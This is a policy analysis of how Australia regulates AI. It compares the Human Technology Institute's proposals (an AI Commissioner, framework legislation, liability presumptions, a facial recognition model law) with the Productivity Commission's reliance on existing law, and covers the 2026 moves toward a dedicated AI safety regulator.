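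ASIC does not think enforcement alone is enough. It acknowledges likely gaps and uncertainties in how existing law prevents AI risks, particularly while developers are building a system, and it supported the mandatory guardrails that the government later dropped. It also asked for penalties "that go beyond the cost of doing business". As a regulator, ASIC has an interest in wider powers, so its support for new duties is not conclusive, but it knows better than most what it can prove under the present law.

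### The proposed AI Commissioner

HTI's main institutional proposal in 2023 was an AI Commissioner. The title suggests an official who investigates and punishes, but Davis and colleagues propose an independent expert adviser. The Commissioner would:

- advise and support regulators, policy makers, government and business;
- watch for important developments in AI and new risks of harm;
- study AI's effects, especially on people who are already disadvantaged;
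- draw together federal, state and territory policy;
- consult experts, industry and community groups continuously.

The idea came from the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 report *Human Rights and Technology*, which recommended an "AI Safety Commissioner" with almost identical functions. The submission cites strong support for such a body in the Commission's consultations. It also discloses that two of its three authors were responsible for the Commission's recommendation, so the two documents are not independent endorsements.

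The submission does not explain why HTI preferred an adviser to a new enforcer, but the choice fits the rest of its argument. If the same duties apply whatever tool a company uses, the regulators who already enforce those duties should handle AI as well, but they lack technical knowledge. ASIC later made a related case against a single AI regulator. It argued that existing regulators know their industries, and that a new one would make it harder for companies to tell which regime applies and for consumers to know where to complain. It conceded that a separate AI law and regulator would probably close gaps in coverage that the other options would leave.

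People can ignore an adviser. In *Australia's National AI Plan looks good on paper*, the lawyer Ryan Zahrai (2025) illustrates this with Robodebt, a federal scheme that used an automated and unlawful method to calculate welfare debts. Zahrai notes that the national AI ethics principles and official guidance on automated decisions both existed during the scheme's later years. Officials continued the scheme against internal legal advice until litigation and a royal commission forced the government to account for it. Better technical advice would hardly have stopped people who were disregarding legal advice. It is more likely to help a regulator that wants to act but does not understand the system it is dealing with.

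### Support for regulators since 2024

HTI repeated its call for enforcement when the government proposed the guardrails. In University of Technology Sydney's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024), Santow said reform was overdue but that regulators "should do more now to enforce the laws we already have". Davis, quoted in the same statement, discussed the new voluntary standard for businesses and did not mention enforcement.

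The pattern was similar in December 2025, when the Human Technology Institute (HTI) responded to the National AI Plan. Santow told HTI that legal protections "are only as good as our ways of applying and enforcing them", and that the government now had to say how it would support regulators. Davis concentrated on speed and privacy reform. He put his name to the enforcement claim in 2023, but Santow has since done most of the public arguing for it.

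The government's first response was the AI Safety Institute, for which the National AI Plan set aside $29.9 million. Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* says it would monitor risks, work directly with regulators and guide the public and private sectors. The Institute resembles HTI's AI Commissioner, but it sits inside the industry department and so lacks the statutory independence HTI wanted. Zahrai objects that the Institute cannot halt or penalise an unsafe system.

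Coordination between regulators has improved too. AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026) reported in June that four regulators, covering competition, communications, online safety and privacy, had signed an agreement to share information and coordinate their responses to digital platforms. But participants in the 2024 symposium had ranked poor collaboration only eighth among the barriers. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which six ministers issued jointly in July 2026, promises work on privacy, consumer law, workplace safety and automated decisions, but announces no money for the regulators who would enforce the results.

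In November 2026, after the Medicare incident, the government went further than HTI had asked in 2023 and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age, it would be able to penalise AI companies that breach mandatory safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, which would give the government some of the access to AI systems that Davis and colleagues thought regulators might lack. But the regulator's announced targets are AI companies, and the OAIC would still be responsible for dealing with a retailer that scans its customers' faces.

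## Whether Australia also needs AI-specific law

Most participants in the debate accept Davis's premise that existing law applies to AI, but they disagree about whether Australia needs AI-specific law as well. The government rejected standalone AI legislation in its National AI Plan. Eleven months later, in November 2026, it announced a safety regulator that will enforce duties written only for AI companies.

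### The case for relying on existing law

The Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser, has made the fullest case against new law. In *The right approach to AI regulation*, commissioner Stephen King (2024) described calls for AI-specific rules as "largely misguided", because consumer, competition, privacy and anti-discrimination laws already cover most uses of AI. He accepted that these laws have flaws, but argued that governments should first explain how they apply to a real use of AI, then amend them if necessary, and write new law only if a serious risk remains.

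The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) adds that governments should compare an AI system with what would happen without it. The alternative might be a licensed human driver, who sometimes crashes, instead of a self-driving car, or a remote clinic with too few qualified staff instead of a diagnostic tool. A rule that keeps such a tool off the market can therefore cause unnoticed harm. The Commission also expects a general AI Act to create uncertainty, because courts would have to settle its meaning and a ruling about competition might not carry over to health care.

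King's other argument is that developers may avoid Australia, which he calls a "market minnow", if it adopts unusual rules. Without such rules, Australians will often get products built to meet European standards anyway.

The National AI Plan reached a similar conclusion. *Keep Australians safe*, its chapter on safety by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, keeps established laws as the foundation. Each regulator remains responsible for its own field and reports gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute. The chapter relies partly on the Treasury review of consumer law, which found only minor points to clarify. It also promises that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the final report of an inquiry that ended in December 2025, endorsed the plan's approach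 and recommended technology-specific rules only as a last resort.

### The case for dedicated legislation

Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy group, and the Australian Human Rights Commission both want dedicated AI legislation. Supporters of such legislation can argue that laws written for other problems each cover part of the harm and leave the injured person to work out which one applies. A single statute could give that person a clear right and a regulator to go to.

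A December 2025 article in The Conversation called reliance on existing law "false hope", arguing that large technology companies are hard to hold liable because they look for loopholes. Its examples include Google and OpenAI invoking fair use in copyright law, and Meta and TikTok invoking immunity for harmful content. But both rules are American, and Australia has neither a general fair use exception nor an equivalent immunity, so the examples are better evidence of how these companies litigate than of gaps in Australian law.

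Britain is a closer comparison because it has also relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found existing law "patchy and confused". That finding was about British law, but Australia has no federal equivalent of Britain's Human Rights Act, so Australians have little reason to assume that their own law is more complete.

Other critics of the plan worried more about the signal it sent. One contributor to Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, a collection of academics' comments, feared that technology companies would conclude they could put profit before Australians' safety.

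Critics on both sides have argued against the general position rather than against Davis by name. King's article and the Commission's 2024 submission do not mention him, and the Conversation article is about the government's plan. By contrast, Davis, Sacher and Santow disputed the Commission's interim report in detail in their September 2025 *Submission to the Productivity Commission*.

### HTI's proposals of 2023

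Davis and HTI stand between these camps. Like the Commission, they start with existing law and leave AI-specific law until last. But in August 2023 Davis and colleagues also proposed an Australian AI Act, in the form of framework legislation. Such a statute sets common definitions, bodies and rule-making powers, and leaves most duties in other laws. The Act would have four functions:

- to carry reforms that official reviews had already recommended, including changes to other statutes;
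- to define key terms, such as what counts as "reasons" for a decision that AI helped to make;
- to establish the AI Commissioner;
- to let a minister make detailed rules, such as an assurance framework for industry.

The assurance framework would have been a structured check of an AI project's risks and safeguards. HTI modelled it on the framework New South Wales applies to its own agencies. Those agencies assess their own AI projects but send any worth more than $5 million to a review committee.

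HTI also wanted Australians to have protection equivalent to that of people in the European Union, without copying the text of the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft. It thought a single comprehensive statute would not suit Australia. The EU Act protects people largely by imposing detailed duties on high-risk systems, so a statute that mainly defines terms can match it only if the duties come from elsewhere. HTI expected them to come from other laws and from rules made under the statute, but gave no test for deciding when protection was equivalent.

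King would reply that Australians often benefit from European rules without Australia passing its own. The Human Technology Institute gave a good counterexample in its October 2024 submission. Meta had let European customers refuse to have their personal data used to train its generative AI, but had not offered Australians the same choice because no Australian law required it. However, the European right comes from general data protection law, so the example is a better argument for strengthening the Privacy Act than for passing an AI Act.

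### The facial recognition model law

The model law that Davis, Lauren Perry and Santow wrote for facial recognition covers verification, which checks that a person is who they claim to be, and identification, which picks a person out of a group. It also covers analysis, which tries to infer something such as mood from a face.

Anyone developing or deploying one of these systems would first have to complete an impact assessment. If the assessment rated the use as high-risk, the law would prohibit it, subject to three exceptions:

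- The regulator could allow a use that international human rights law justifies, such as a tool that helps blind people to read the emotions of those around them.
- Police and security agencies could use the technology for specific reasons, with additional protections.
- Researchers could use it for genuine academic work, with legal and ethical safeguards.

Using facial recognition to unlock an online account would usually be low-risk and so remain lawful, but an employer would probably be prohibited from scanning staff to monitor their behaviour. A retailer wanting to scan shoppers would have to assess the risk before installing cameras, rather than learn years later how a regulator and a tribunal interpreted the privacy exceptions.

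### The guardrails options

The government's paper of September 2024 proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Among other things, organisations would have to test their systems, keep records, make sure that people could intervene, tell people about decisions made with AI and let them challenge the results. The paper offered three ways of putting the guardrails into law, which the Productivity Commission and HTI judged differently:

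| Option | How it would work | Productivity Commission, October 2024 | Human Technology Institute, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific | Amend existing laws field by field | Acceptable | Not enough alone |
| 2. Framework | Pass a framework Act and amend existing laws to apply it | Worth considering | Suitable |
| 3. Whole-of-economy | Pass an AI Act with its own enforceable duties | Ruled out | Suitable |

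So HTI backed Option 2 or Option 3, provided the drafting was careful. It feared that amending laws field by field would produce inconsistent rules, while harms continued and businesses remained unsure of their duties. It also wanted the law to settle who is liable when several companies contribute to one system. If the government chose Option 3, HTI preferred a law closer to Canada's draft AI law than to the EU Act, because the Canadian draft was simpler. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025.

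That submission lists four authors, and Davis is not one of them. HTI supported the two options on the assumption that the government had already decided to pursue AI-specific duties, and expressed no view on whether the overall mix of neutral and specific law was right.

Davis signed the September 2025 submission, which favoured framework legislation. He and his colleagues called this a "third way" between a deliberately permissive approach, which they associated with the Trump administration, and detailed legislation like the EU's. The framework had grown since 2023 and would now do much more than define terms. It would require developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to reduce risks, and would presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects.

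By then, HTI's main dispute with the Commission was about timing. In its interim report, the Commission wanted the government to pause the guardrails while it reviewed existing law for gaps. HTI wanted the government to keep working on the guardrails during a quick review limited to the greatest risks.

HTI also objected that the Commission had estimated the economic gains from AI, at $116 billion over ten years, but not the cost of its harms. It pointed to Robodebt, which was supposed to save $1.7 billion and led to $2.4 billion in payouts. The objection is fair, but Robodebt is weaker support for it, because the scheme did not use AI, as HTI acknowledges, and was already unlawful under existing law.

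### Decisions people cannot see

A right is of little use to people who don't know an organisation has breached it. "A lot of the decision-making is invisible," Davis told AAP when the National AI Plan came out (*National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, Canberra Daily, 2025). He said people might not know a company had collected their data, let alone used it to refuse them a service or charge them more.

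HTI wanted deployers to tell people how to seek human review of any AI decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, which it said included decisions about employment opportunities. A woman rejected by the invented Sydney employer's hiring tool could then ask for an explanation, but she still would not see that the tool shortlisted women at half the rate of men. The guardrails on testing and record-keeping would matter more, because they would help a regulator compare the results for all 200 applicants.

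The best reply is that human decisions are often invisible too. A recruiter who throws away a résumé rarely explains why, and may not know. Software at least produces scores that somebody can check, although it can also repeat the same mistake for every employer that buys it. Parliament could also amend privacy law to require notice and explanations for all significant automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI. Invisible decisions are therefore a strong reason for new law, but a weaker reason for law specifically about AI. Davis's remarks fit this conclusion, since the reform he asked for that day concerned privacy.

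### Developers and deployers

Many AI developers are overseas, where, as the Clearview case showed, a finding under Australian law may achieve little.

HTI proposes a presumption of liability. If an AI system's decision causes unjustified harm, the law would treat the deployer as liable unless the deployer proved that someone else, such as the developer, was responsible. The rejected applicant could make her claim against the Sydney employer, and the employer would have to deal with the American vendor. To make this workable, developers would test their systems first and give deployers enough information about the training data. A deployer could rely on the developer's test results as long as it used the system as intended.

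Davis told AAP that the "chain of liability is even more important in an AI-driven world". He compared the change to the product liability reforms of the mid-twentieth century, which stopped companies from selling unsafe goods without consequence. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because product liability mainly targets the manufacturer, whereas HTI's presumption starts with the business that dealt with the injured person and relies on it to pass the cost back. A small company with a weak contract may be unable to do so, and might then choose its vendors more carefully or stop using AI where it would have helped.

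The Productivity Commission agrees that responsibility should fall on whoever can control a risk, and that developers control the quality of the technology. King's practical objection is that a developer can leave Australia. That threat is more credible from a small specialist vendor than from a company with millions of Australian customers. The government's November plan will test it. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier company (one that builds the most capable models) that wants to operate in Australia. Because the government can restrict access to Australian customers, it has some power over companies whose offices and staff are elsewhere.

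### Duties before harm occurs

Discrimination and negligence claims usually begin after someone has been harmed. The guardrails would require organisations to look for problems before and during use. The Productivity Commission objects to basing rules on "speculated harms" because it expects such rules to be too broad. For general-purpose models, it would rather wait for real risks to emerge. It adds that negligence and consumer law may be enough where people can reverse a harm or receive compensation for it.

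HTI has some evidence that organisations do not reliably take precautions when they have a choice. In a 2024 index it cites, only 23% of surveyed organisations had specific oversight and control measures. It also cites an audit of the Australian Taxation Office, which had not completed a data ethics assessment for 74% of the 43 AI models it was using. Both figures suggest that voluntary guidance has limited effect, though neither shows that anybody was hurt.

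Making the checks compulsory does not guarantee that they work. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of hiring software, but HTI reports that companies sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results. HTI therefore wanted outside auditors to check most high-risk systems, and regulators to check the riskiest.

HTI was also cautious about letting people sue merely because an organisation had broken a guardrail, since they might not have suffered any harm. It preferred a "piggy-back" provision, which lets someone who already has a legal claim use the breach to support it. In its example, a bank refuses credit to a small company because of a scoring tool that works well for large companies but badly for small ones. The company sues the bank for failing to act as a prudent banker, and the bank's failure to test the tool helps prove the claim. The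 provision would not help the shoppers in Davis's car park example if they had no existing claim, so they would depend on a regulator.

Australian work safety law already imposes duties before harm occurs, so the guardrails would not introduce a new principle. The Commission's objection is persuasive for uses that nobody can yet describe, but much less so for hiring and credit, where the likely errors are well known and an organisation can test for them.

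### Severe accidents and the policy change of 2026

Another objection is that parliament did not design consumer law for severe accidents from advanced AI. The law is poorly suited to accidents that injure thousands of people who never bought anything, or that cost more than the developer could pay. HTI also notes that a defect in an AI product may arise only after sale, which makes it unclear how the defences in product liability law apply.

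The Treasury's finding that consumers have the same protection for AI as for other products does not answer this, because Australia does not rely on consumer law alone for dangerous products. For example, a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells most medicines. The Commission's reasoning does not cover this case either, since nobody can fully reverse or compensate for a large enough accident. Its best remaining argument is that such harms are still uncertain and that poorly targeted rules would lose real benefits.

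In late 2024, a Senate committee recommended an AI law covering the whole economy. The government kept to its plan through the first half of 2026, repeating in its response to the committee that established laws would remain the foundation (Australian Government, 2026). Its position began to change in July, when ministers promised a digital duty of care, which the government said would require AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm in advance. The ministers also promised to examine how consumer law deals with retailers that use surveillance to set prices, and with AI agents that shop for people.

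*Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a rapid review after the Medicare incident made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned behaviour by AI systems. The new regulator came with six obligations for frontier companies. According to Mills's *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026), legislation should follow in early 2027, and the government has not yet specified the penalties.

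This is consistent with HTI's view that parliament should legislate for a specific technology when technology-neutral law is inadequate, but HTI did not propose it. In October 2024 the institute said it had not reached a view on how to regulate general-purpose AI, and most of its examples concerned decisions about individuals, such as credit and employment. The six obligations would not apply to the Sydney employer, because it builds no models. The second round of privacy reform, on which the government was still consulting in July, is more likely to change how the employer screens applicants.
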